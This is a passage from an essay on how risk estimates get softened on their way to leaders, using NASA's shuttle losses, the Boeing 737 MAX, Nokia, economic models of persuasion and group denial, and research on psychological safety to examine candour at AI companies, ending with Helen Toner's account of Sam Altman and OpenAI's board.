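The evidence on whether internal chat helps is mixed. Dibble cites a 1999 study by Sussman and Sproull in which people who gave bad news by email explained it more fully and distorted it less. In his own experiment, students were equally reluctant to give a friend bad news whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Writing may make a warning more accurate without making people more willing to give it. Other people can also read open chat, and Bond and Anderson's participants hesitated when they thought someone could see them. Chat could even make employees less willing to speak up,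 since Morrison and Milliken expect those who communicate a lot to form shared beliefs more easily, including the belief that speaking up is futile.

Some of the software findings are more encouraging for AI companies. People with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report a defect that could harm others, and many safety researchers chose their jobs because they worry about harm. The finding about fault suggests that researchers will be franker about a model another team built than about safeguards they designed themselves.

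Companies could counter these pressures by encouraging staff to raise problems, but few promise much in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk culture, the norms and habits that shape how staff handle risk, eight companies scored 10% or lower. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, partly for interviewing its engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic scored 50% for requiring regular information security training, though such training does little to help bad news reach a chief executive.

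Stelling and colleagues scored "speak-up culture" separately. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each got 90%, largely because they let staff report breaches of the framework anonymously. Most of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. Even a good reporting channel may miss softened estimates. A manager who changes "moderate" to "low" in a summary may not have broken any rule, so the researcher who wrote "moderate" may have no breach to report.

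Neither Campos and colleagues nor Stelling and colleagues measured what staff report to their leaders. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and they caution that a company's internal practice may be stronger or weaker than its public promises. An AI company could test its own reporting by comparing the estimates its researchers first wrote with the versions its chief executive and board received.

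## What postmortems of failed projects found

After a disaster, investigators can often compare what staff believed with what leaders said by reading emails and memos from the time and questioning their authors. Four well-known cases are the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and the decline of Nokia's smartphones. In all four, some people close to the work were more worried than their leaders appeared to be. It is much less clear how often anyone created that gap on purpose.

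### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal, in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, reports that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the very low ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

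Engineers also disagreed with each other about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to cause a mission to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, estimated it at 1 in 100,000.

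The record of earlier rockets supported the pessimists. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100.

NASA officials rejected this comparison in a February 1985 document about flights that would carry a plutonium power supply. They argued that the earlier rockets were uncrewed, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also said that crewed programs relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. But many of the engineers judged the risk to be about 1 in 100, so their judgment can't have been the source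 of the managers' figure. The managers seem to have based it on how safe a crewed vehicle had to be.

Feynman suggested two possible explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that it would keep funding them, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. He did not choose between them, and he cited no private note in which a manager gave a higher figure. His comparison is also slightly unfair to the managers, because he interviewed the engine engineers after the accident, when they knew that a shuttle could be lost, while the 1985 document was written before it.

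#### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade studying the records of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she set out to test whether the decision was misconduct, which she took to require breaking rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that it was a disastrous mistake by people who had followed the rules.

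Vaughan's explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as routine because no disaster followed earlier ones. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When some did, engineers looked for the cause and tried a fix, such as adding heat-resistant putty, and the next shuttle came home safely. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how this looked at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the fix had worked. Some of the worst damage happened in such unusual conditions that engineers did not expect it again. Other damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

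On one shuttle flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of its radius deep. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three, which could look like rigorous reasoning. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers did not intend the beam to crack, so they no longer know how much margin they have.

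The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight without losing a crew. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of such a record was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79, or 79%

If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance of 24 safe flights was almost 100%. That outcome was nearly as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers', so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind about which was right. For the same reason, an AI company that had released 24 models without a catastrophe would have learned little about whether the risk from the next one was 1% or 0.001%.

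Vaughan also argues that nobody was hiding the O-ring problem from top management, since everyone at NASA knew about it. But senior reviewers depended on the project groups for information, and the conclusion sent upward from each review was that the erosion was safe to fly with. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure can obscure how serious a problem is even if no one is concealing it.

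The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts that the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster blamed "incomplete and misleading information" among other failures. The commission thought that the people who approved the launch would probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. It also found that NASA had required a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to persuade managers.

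Vaughan's finding counts strongly against the idea that managers knowingly launched a doomed shuttle. It is weaker evidence that they reported risk honestly, because someone can obey every rule and still choose a reassuring figure. Her account explains why NASA accepted damaged O-rings, but not why its managers stated a risk of 1 in 100,000. They could have approved the launch in good faith and still exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to the people who paid for it.

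### Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

Under NASA's design rules, the shuttle's external tank was not supposed to shed debris, but it did on most flights. This alarmed engineers at first, but as shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

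Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another shuttle, Atlantis. NASA's headquarters safety office then estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off that area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later found that it had come off on about 10% of flights. The safety office had started its count after the earlier known losses, counted flights without usable photographs as flights without foam loss, and included a matching part on the right side that had never been seen to shed foam. The board called this calculation "sleight-of-hand". That phrase implies an intent to mislead, but a careless analyst could have made the same errors.

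Managers used these arguments to justify flying again. Linda Ham, who led the team managing Columbia's flight, had attended the review that accepted them and had not objected. On January 21, while Columbia was in orbit, she emailed her boss that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". The email shows that she privately thought the argument was bad, but she still seems to have believed that foam was harmless.

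#### How requests for images lapsed

Engineers noticed the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The chair of the group reviewing the film asked a shuttle manager for images, a contractor's manager phoned another shuttle manager, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed the engineering department. On January 22 NASA asked the Defense Department to start preparing but cancelled the request within 90 minutes.

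The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Linda Ham, who chaired the shuttle's mission management team, heard about a request for images of the possible damage to the shuttle and asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them. They said no. She did not ask the team that was assessing the damage. According to notes from the time, she also said that even if they saw something, "we couldn't do anything about it". NASA had not checked whether this was true, and the board later described rescue and repair plans that might have saved the crew.

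The assessment team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request for images, although it was partly a response to someone else's request. A manager had said that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was dangerous before it could get the images it needed to assess that danger.

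Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Other team members told the board that they feared ridicule if they spoke up. This resembles the MUM effect, but Rocha had already asked for images in writing, so his managers had some warning.

#### How the analysis reached managers

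Meanwhile, the team estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater. Engineers had tested Crater on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. The team discounted this result because the model had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for the tiles' stronger lower layer. The team concluded that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, but stressed that it was very unsure where the foam had hit and how well the model worked for such a large piece.

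On the morning of January 24, the team spent 40 minutes explaining this to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. One slide's title referred to the "conservatism" of the test data. The foam was much larger than anything in the tests, but this appeared only near the bottom of the slide. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that a better title would have described the models as irrelevant.

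An hour later, McCormack summarized the analysis for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it had hit. Ham asked whether the absence of a burn-through meant that there was no catastrophic damage, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked to see the supporting analysis, and the official minutes left out the discussion. The night before, a flight director had emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

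Engineers did some of the softening. Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at another NASA center, prepared scenarios for a landing with damaged tires. He sent the favorable results to a wide group, including members of the assessment team, but shared the worst scenario only with his managers and a few engineers.

#### Whether managers knew

The managers had a motive to play down the foam strike. They were trying to launch a part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and treating the strike as a danger could have delayed the next flight. On January 22, Ham asked two colleagues whether they could say that no lost foam could ever endanger the shuttle. One of them, Lambert Austin, replied "NO" and explained how a strike could destroy part of the shuttle. But two days later, McCormack told her that the experts had found no such danger in this case.

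The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had "unknowingly imposed barriers" to engineers' concerns, and the emails support this. The engineers wanted images, but they also believed their own conclusion that the shuttle could land safely, and Rocha endorsed it in writing on January 26. Managers therefore received a conclusion that was already too optimistic and missed most of the doubts attached to it. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its agreement with her about the causes is not independent support for her theory.

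### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, describes what Boeing employees had known.

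In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the company did not tell the regulator about the simulator result. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off the software, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

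Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that their pilots would not need simulator training. The committee's staff obtained a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who carried out safety checks on the regulator's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The second figure is some of the most direct evidence in these cases that staff were afraid to speak up, though it does not show how many kept quiet about a particular danger.

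Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737, wrote to the head of the program in June 2018 to recommend stopping production. He said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. He was worried that exhausted workers would make mistakes on the assembly line. The committee's staff blamed the crashes mainly on the design of MCAS and how Boeing and the regulator had handled it, so his warning did not predict the main causes they identified.

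The best evidence of deliberate shading comes from after the first MAX crash. In November 2018 Boeing publicly described the plane as "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that an internal review had by then identified MCAS as a safety issue and that the company had begun to redesign it. Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle the case in 2022, without admitting or denying the findings. The company had given the public a more reassuring account of the risk than its own engineers had given the company that same month. Muilenburg may still have believed that the plane was safe to fly until the new software was ready, in which case he shaded the risk by omission.

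### Nokia's smartphones

Of the four cases, Nokia's loss of the smartphone market is the closest to the problem of keeping up morale. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 people, including top managers, middle managers and engineers, about the period from 2005 to 2010. Nokia was the world's largest phone maker when Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and its Symbian operating system soon looked outdated.

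Top managers were afraid of rivals and shareholders. They pushed middle managers to deliver new phones quickly, but did not fully tell them how serious the outside threat was. They were also reluctant to admit publicly that Symbian was inferior, since investors, suppliers and customers might have abandoned the company before it had a replacement for the software.

Middle managers were more afraid of their superiors and of one another. They worried that their bosses would think them incapable or unambitious if they reported delays or technical problems, so they kept quiet or gave optimistic accounts. Top managers therefore thought Nokia's software was in better shape than it was. They kept asking for more phones and neglected the slower work of building a new operating system.

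Shading by managers and shading by leaders could reinforce each other. Middle managers who did not know how far behind Nokia was had less reason to risk their careers by reporting delays, and without those reports leaders had less reason to change course. The same could happen in an AI company whose leaders hide their worries from staff. Hiding them might preserve morale for a while, but employees who think their leaders are relaxed about a danger may also think evidence of it is unwelcome.

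Some of this shading was probably deliberate, since people told the interviewers that they had held things back. But Vuori and Huy interviewed them several years after the events, when Nokia's failure was well known. A middle manager might remember being silenced when he had only been unsure, and fear of a boss is a more flattering explanation than bad judgment. Honest reports might not have saved Nokia either, because Apple and Google were very good at software.

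### What studying failures leaves out

Investigators choose these cases because something went wrong. To find out how well an ignored warning predicts failure, they would also have to count the projects that ignored similar warnings and succeeded.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 projects fail, and that leaders had ignored a serious warning in 18 of those 20. Anyone who studied only the failures would find an ignored warning 90% of the time. Suppose leaders had also ignored serious warnings in 392 of the 980 successful projects. The failure rate would then be

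with an ignored warning: 18 ÷ (18 + 392) ≈ 4.4%

without one: 2 ÷ (2 + 588) ≈ 0.3%

Projects that ignored a warning would be about 13 times as likely to fail, but about 96% of them would still succeed. If instead 90% of the successful projects had ignored a warning, the failure rate would be 2% whether or not a project had ignored one, and the warnings would not have predicted failure. Researchers can't distinguish these two situations using only postmortems of failed projects.

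Hindsight makes the problem worse, because investigators know which of many warnings to look for. Columbia's managers had seen foam hit shuttles for more than 20 years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified seven flights that lost foam from the same part of the tank, and only the last ended in disaster. A manager who always predicted that falling foam would not destroy the shuttle would have been right on 112 of the first 113 flights. That is an accurate forecast, but one such loss in 113 flights is far too many for someone responsible for a crew.

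Near misses give some idea of what postmortems of failures leave out. In 1988 debris damaged the space shuttle Atlantis in about 700 places and knocked off one tile. That tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate, and the commander thought that without the plate the heat might have burned through. If it had, a commission would have spent months examining warnings that few people now remember.

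Feynman made a partial check of this kind by also examining parts of the shuttle that had not failed. Challenger's main engines worked perfectly on its last flight, but he found that NASA had gradually loosened its standards for approving them too. Originally, sample parts had to run without failure for twice as long as the part NASA wanted to approve. When turbine blades began to crack, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which they had first found cracks. Some later tests produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Officials also stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke completely.

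Standards had slipped in both the part that failed and a part that worked, so no one could have predicted from the slippage alone which would fail first. But Feynman saw no sign of lowered standards in the shuttle's flight software, which a separate group tested as a customer looking for faults would. The software department kept its standards under the same budget worries and launch schedule as the departments that lowered theirs.

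## Why a leader might reassure staff, and what it costs

The leaders in these cases may have had good reasons to sound confident. Staff who think a project is doomed may stop trying, and frightened staff may make worse decisions. Economists have modelled when a leader gains by reassuring people, and management researchers have studied teams in which people can or can't speak frankly.

### The case for reassurance

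How hard people work depends partly on how likely they think success is, and each person gets only a share of what their work is worth to the group. Suppose an AI company gets bad news about a safety method. Another month of work on it would still be worth $50,000 to the company, but the engineer doing it would get only $5,000 of that and wouldn't work the month for less than $10,000. The engineer will stop if they accept the news, but may carry on if they still expect a breakthrough, which would benefit the company.

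*Hiding an inconvenient truth*, by Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters, turns this problem into a two-player game. Each player can contribute to a common project, but only the leader, who moves first, knows whether it is worth little, a lot or something in between. In the middle case, both do better if both contribute, but each does better still by holding back while the other contributes. A follower who sees the leader contribute, and knows only that the project is worth something, has reason to contribute too. That reason disappears if the follower learns that the value is in the middle, so the leader gains by hiding it.

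A leader's confidence can also help people work toward the same goal. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2011), in *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture*, modelled a leader who announces a plan, lets staff start work, and then learns more before making the final decision. Staff know that the leader may change course, so each of them guesses what the final plan will be, and their work is poorly coordinated because their guesses differ. A resolute leader, who gives too much weight to their first judgment, is less likely to change course, so staff can safely follow the announced plan. Up to a point, the gain in coordination outweighs the harm from giving too little weight to what the leader learns later.

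One of their examples is Howard Stringer, who ran Sony when it was promoting Blu-ray discs. Engineers, content producers and shops all hesitated to invest in a format that might fail, but it could succeed only if they all invested. Stringer's firmness helped to coordinate them, at the risk of committing Sony to a losing technology. Resolute leaders also learn less. Staff who expect the leader to ignore what they know stop acting on it, so the leader can't learn it by watching them. This loss is greatest when staff have very precise information, as the researchers closest to a dangerous system may.

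*Visionaries, Managers, and Strategic Direction* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 2000) suggests a way to keep some of the benefit of a biased leader with less of the harm. Employees with a good idea may earn a reward only if the company carries it out, so a chief executive known to favor certain projects gives people more reason to come up with ideas for them. But profits may rise further if objective managers decide which projects to investigate. An AI company could similarly let a confident chief executive set its direction while someone less attached to that direction estimates the risk.

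Alarm may also make a group worse at dealing with danger. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organizations respond to a threat by taking in less information, concentrating control in fewer hands and falling back on familiar habits, a pattern they called threat rigidity. They based the idea on a review of earlier research rather than new data, according to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that the theory was popular but had developed little, and that researchers still needed to clarify which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

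Even if the theory is right, it only partly supports reassuring staff. Rigid staff might miss the unfamiliar signs of a new danger, but staff who believe there is no danger have no reason to look for them. The arguments about coordination also support confidence in what the company will do, not confidence that it is safe, and a chief executive can hold firmly to a plan while admitting that it is risky.

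### How much a rational audience will believe

Reassurance works only if staff believe it, and they know that their leader wants them to stay calm. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a persuader can sway a perfectly rational audience that understands the persuader's motive. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants by designing the investigation carefully and reporting its result honestly.

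The same reasoning applies to a leader who wants staff to stay committed to a project. Suppose everyone agrees that the project has a 40% chance of being safe enough, and staff stay committed only if they believe the chance is at least 60%. Without more information, they give up. If the leader always tells them the truth, they stay committed 40% of the time.

The leader can do better by committing in advance to a different policy. The leader will say "fine" whenever the project is safe, and also in a fraction q of the cases in which it is not. When staff hear "fine", the probability that the project is safe is

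0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6q)

The leader wants the largest q that keeps this probability at or above 0.6, which is 4/9, or about 44%. Out of 90 such projects, 36 are safe and 54 are unsafe. The leader says "fine" about all 36 safe projects and 24 of the unsafe ones. Staff therefore hear "fine" about 60 projects, or 67% of the total, and 40% of those messages are wrong.

Staff gain nothing from this policy. Hearing "fine" leaves them indifferent between staying committed and giving up, and if they don't hear it, they give up, as they would have done anyway.

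A leader could keep staff committed to some unsafe projects without saying anything false, by choosing a weak safety test. Suppose the test passes every safe project and 44% of unsafe ones, and the company publishes every result. Staff will stay committed to the projects that pass, even if they know exactly how weak the test is. The result is the same as if the leader had announced a plan to mislead staff about 44% of unsafe projects, which no leader would do.

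This works only if the leader has to keep to the policy. The law requires Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor to report the investigation's full outcome. A leader under no such obligation will say "fine" about all 90 projects, safe or not, because only "fine" keeps staff committed. Staff expect this, so the word gives them no information. They still put the chance of safety at 0.4, so they give up on every project, including the 36 safe ones. The leader would do better if forced to tell the truth, because staff would then stay committed to those 36. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) gives the equivalent result for the courtroom, where the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

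Most real leaders are only partly credible. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers official reports that follow a set policy some of the time and otherwise contain whatever the person in charge wants. Suppose an AI company's safety reports are honest unless the leader rewrites them, and a rewritten report always reads "fine". If staff think the leader rewrites 40% of reports, a "fine" report implies a 62.5% chance that the project is safe, which is enough to keep them committed. If they think the leader rewrites 50%, the chance falls to 57%, and they give up even on safe projects. A fairly small loss of trust can therefore leave a leader unable to reassure staff.

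A leader may not need a binding promise if staff can see actual test results. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, studied persuaders who design their own tests and can withhold the results. They found that such a persuader can sometimes do as well as one who has committed to a policy. One condition is that the audience can respond in a way the persuader likes no better than the outcomes of that policy. Staff could meet this condition by giving up on a project whenever the leader shows them no results. A rule against false statements would therefore not be enough to stop a leader from keeping staff committed to unsafe projects.

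Real staff don't make these calculations, and some will trust a leader they like, so empty reassurance may work for longer than the model predicts. The model also implies that the staff who think hardest about why the leader is reassuring them would be the first to stop believing it.

### How denial spreads without orders

In the persuasion example, the leader can know something that staff don't. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) instead models how an organization can ignore bad news that everyone in it has seen. People working on a joint project all receive the same news about its prospects. They enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure. When the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away feels better at first but leads to a mistaken decision.

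Whether denial spreads depends on how one person's denial affects the others. In a losing sports team, a player who won't admit that the team is losing keeps running. This slightly improves his teammates' prospects, so they find the truth easier to face and are less inclined to deny it. In a bank that holds bad loans, colleagues who won't admit the problem buy more of them. This makes bankruptcy more likely and the truth more painful, so everyone else is more tempted to look away. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion", and it can happen without orders from above or anyone hiding anything.

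The same people could then respond to the same news with either realism or denial, depending on how they expect their colleagues to respond. In the simplest version of the model, both outcomes are possible, for people who care about hope to a certain degree, if

chance of bad news × (project's value after good news − its value after bad news)

is smaller than

share of a person's payoff that depends on colleagues × loss if everyone carries on after bad news

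Suppose the chance of bad news is 10%, and the project is worth 10 if the news is good and −20 if people carry on after bad news. The gap between those values is 30, so the first quantity is 0.1 × 30 = 3. If 90% of each person's payoff depends on colleagues, the second quantity is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the group can settle into either realism or denial. If only 10% of the payoff depends on colleagues, the second quantity is 2, and the group has only one stable outcome.

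Bénabou expects collective denial to be most common in groups that work on new, complex technologies with a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster, especially if members would lose a lot by leaving. AI companies fit the first part of this description. Their researchers can often find other jobs, but resigning would not protect them from a global catastrophe.

Denial can also spread from leaders to staff. Workers may lose their jobs if managers make overoptimistic decisions, while managers lose little if workers are too optimistic. Workers therefore have more reason to share their managers' denial than managers have to share theirs. When this imbalance is large enough, workers in the model follow their manager, whether the manager denies bad news or faces it.

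Denial can benefit a group if carrying on after bad news is still worthwhile, as in the sports team. Bénabou calls this group morale. If carrying on does harm, denial always leaves the group worse off on average, even after counting the comfort it brings. It also makes good news less reassuring, because people who know they would have explained away a warning can't be sure there wasn't one. A group may therefore want to protect dissenters in advance, knowing its members may not want to listen to them later.

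Some evidence suggests that people in failing businesses believed their own optimism. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold it, although they could have at nearly any point. Bénabou also cites a study which found that mid-level managers at firms that turned mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. They probably wouldn't have done so if they had secretly expected a crash. But neither case shows that people caught their optimism from colleagues, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of thinking across a whole firm.

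### What happens when reassurance is wrong

Reassurance may only postpone the loss of staff. In the example with 90 projects, an honest leader keeps staff committed to the 36 safe ones. A leader who misleads them about 24 unsafe projects keeps them committed to 60 at first. If the truth comes out, staff abandon the 24, leaving the leader with the same 36 projects and staff who feel deceived. The delay could still help if the company can make the unsafe projects safe in the meantime. Nokia's leaders likewise needed time to replace their outdated software, but hiding its weakness may have slowed the replacement.

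Staff also rely on the leader's message when they make their own decisions. An engineer who believes a model is safe may test it less thoroughly, give it more access to the company's systems, or turn down a job on the safety team. A leader who reassures staff only to stop them quitting may influence all these decisions without noticing.

Staff who understand the risk best will probably be the first to realize that the reassurance was false. If they resign, the company loses some of its best forecasters.

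### Psychological safety

A leader can make staff feel safe to speak without telling them that the project is safe. Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, without colleagues embarrassing, rejecting or punishing them for speaking up.

The idea grew partly out of Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected to find fewer errors in well-led units, but as Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* explains, units that rated their nurse managers' coaching more highly had higher rates of detected errors (a correlation of 0.74). Edmondson interpreted this to mean that nurses in these units were more willing to report errors. When she counted only errors known from voluntary reports, the correlation was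 0.79. For errors that investigators also found by reviewing patients' charts, it was 0.31, which could easily be chance in a sample of eight.

A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes open units where nurse managers talked about their own mistakes. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

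Edmondson studied only eight units and could not count undetected errors, so she could not show whether open units made fewer mistakes. But her study shows why leaders shouldn't take a low number of reports as good news. The detected rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. A hospital director who rewarded the units with the lowest rates might have been rewarding staff for not reporting errors. The head of an AI company could make the same mistake by praising the team that reports the fewest safety problems.

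In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) went on to study 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback, discuss errors and experiment. Observers also rated the performance of teams that did more of this higher. Psychological safety accounted for about 63% of the variation in these behaviors when team members rated them, and 35% when observers did.

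Edmondson also predicted that people would speak up more if they thought their team could make good use of what they said, but the evidence for this was mixed once she accounted for psychological safety. Believing in the team's abilities seems to have helped less than believing it was safe to speak, which may weaken the idea that confidence makes people more forthcoming.

A member of one low-scoring team, which produced brochures and other publications, complained that its leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". Some members coped by planning to leave, and others by keeping to themselves. But the study can't show that fear of speaking up caused poor performance, because doing well may also make a team feel safer. State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* describes a later review of many studies, which confirmed most of the predicted links with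 psychological safety but found that many were only moderate in strength.

People can have psychological safety without feeling relaxed about their work. A nurse in one of the more open hospital teams saw the danger as a reason to speak up, explaining that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager".

### Giving staff bad news

Schweiger and DeNisi provide some direct evidence on candor in *Communication with employees following a merger* (1991, reprinted in 2006), a field experiment at a company that had just announced a merger. Employees at one plant received a program of realistic information about the merger, called a "realistic merger preview", while those at another plant received only limited information. The researchers collected data four times and found that the preview reduced the merger's harmful effects on employees.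 The benefits lasted for the whole study, and some measures recovered to about where they had been before the announcement.

The experiment compared only two plants, so some other difference between them could have contributed to the result. The employees also already knew about the merger, so the experiment can't show what happens when a leader reveals a danger nobody had suspected. Staff at AI companies are more like the merger employees, since they already read and argue about the risks of AI. If a leader said nothing, they would still worry and would have one less source of information about those risks.

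Candor about a high risk also need not convince staff that nothing will help, because a leader can present a plan for reducing the risk at the same time. According to *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), organizations can respond less rigidly to emergencies by borrowing methods from high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, and from the training that teaches flight crews to share information and challenge each other.

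A plan can also change how much risk staff will accept. In the persuasion example, staff needed to believe that the chance of safety was at least 60%. That threshold would follow if they valued working on a safe project at +2 and on an unsafe one at −3, because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. Suppose the company now adopts a plan that will detect two-thirds of unsafe projects and stop them before they do harm. If staff lose nothing when a project is stopped, their average loss from working on an unsafe one falls from 3 to 1. They will then stay committed as long as the chance of safety is at least one in three, so the leader can truthfully tell them that the chance is only 40% without losing their commitment.

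Leaders can exaggerate plans too, but staff can check a plan more easily than a leader's private beliefs, for instance by seeing whether the company runs the promised tests and stops projects that fail them. If the plan in this example would catch fewer than about 56% of unsafe projects, an honest leader would lose the staff's commitment, and the staff would be right, by their own standards, to withdraw it.

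## What people inside AI companies say about their leaders' candour

Staff can check whether a company carries out its safety plans, but they mostly have to trust their leaders to say truthfully how dangerous they think its systems are. Since 2023, directors, executives and researchers have said publicly how much they trusted their leaders to do so. Some say a leader misled people. More often they say the company is responding badly to a danger that its leaders openly admit, which is a disagreement about what to do rather than evidence that leaders shade their risk estimates.

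### OpenAI's board and the Musk trial

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors left. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright, as Fortune (2024) reported. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter.

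According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Toner also said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly know how well those processes worked. That could distort a risk estimate even if nobody misstated a probability, because directors who think the safeguards work better than they do will underestimate the danger.

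Toner knew what the board had heard, but not necessarily what Altman believed. In the interview she did not say what he had got wrong about the safety processes. OpenAI rejected her account and pointed to a later review that concluded the board did not fire Altman over the safety of the company's products. That finding doesn't answer her charge, because a chief executive can mislead directors about safety processes even if the products are safe.

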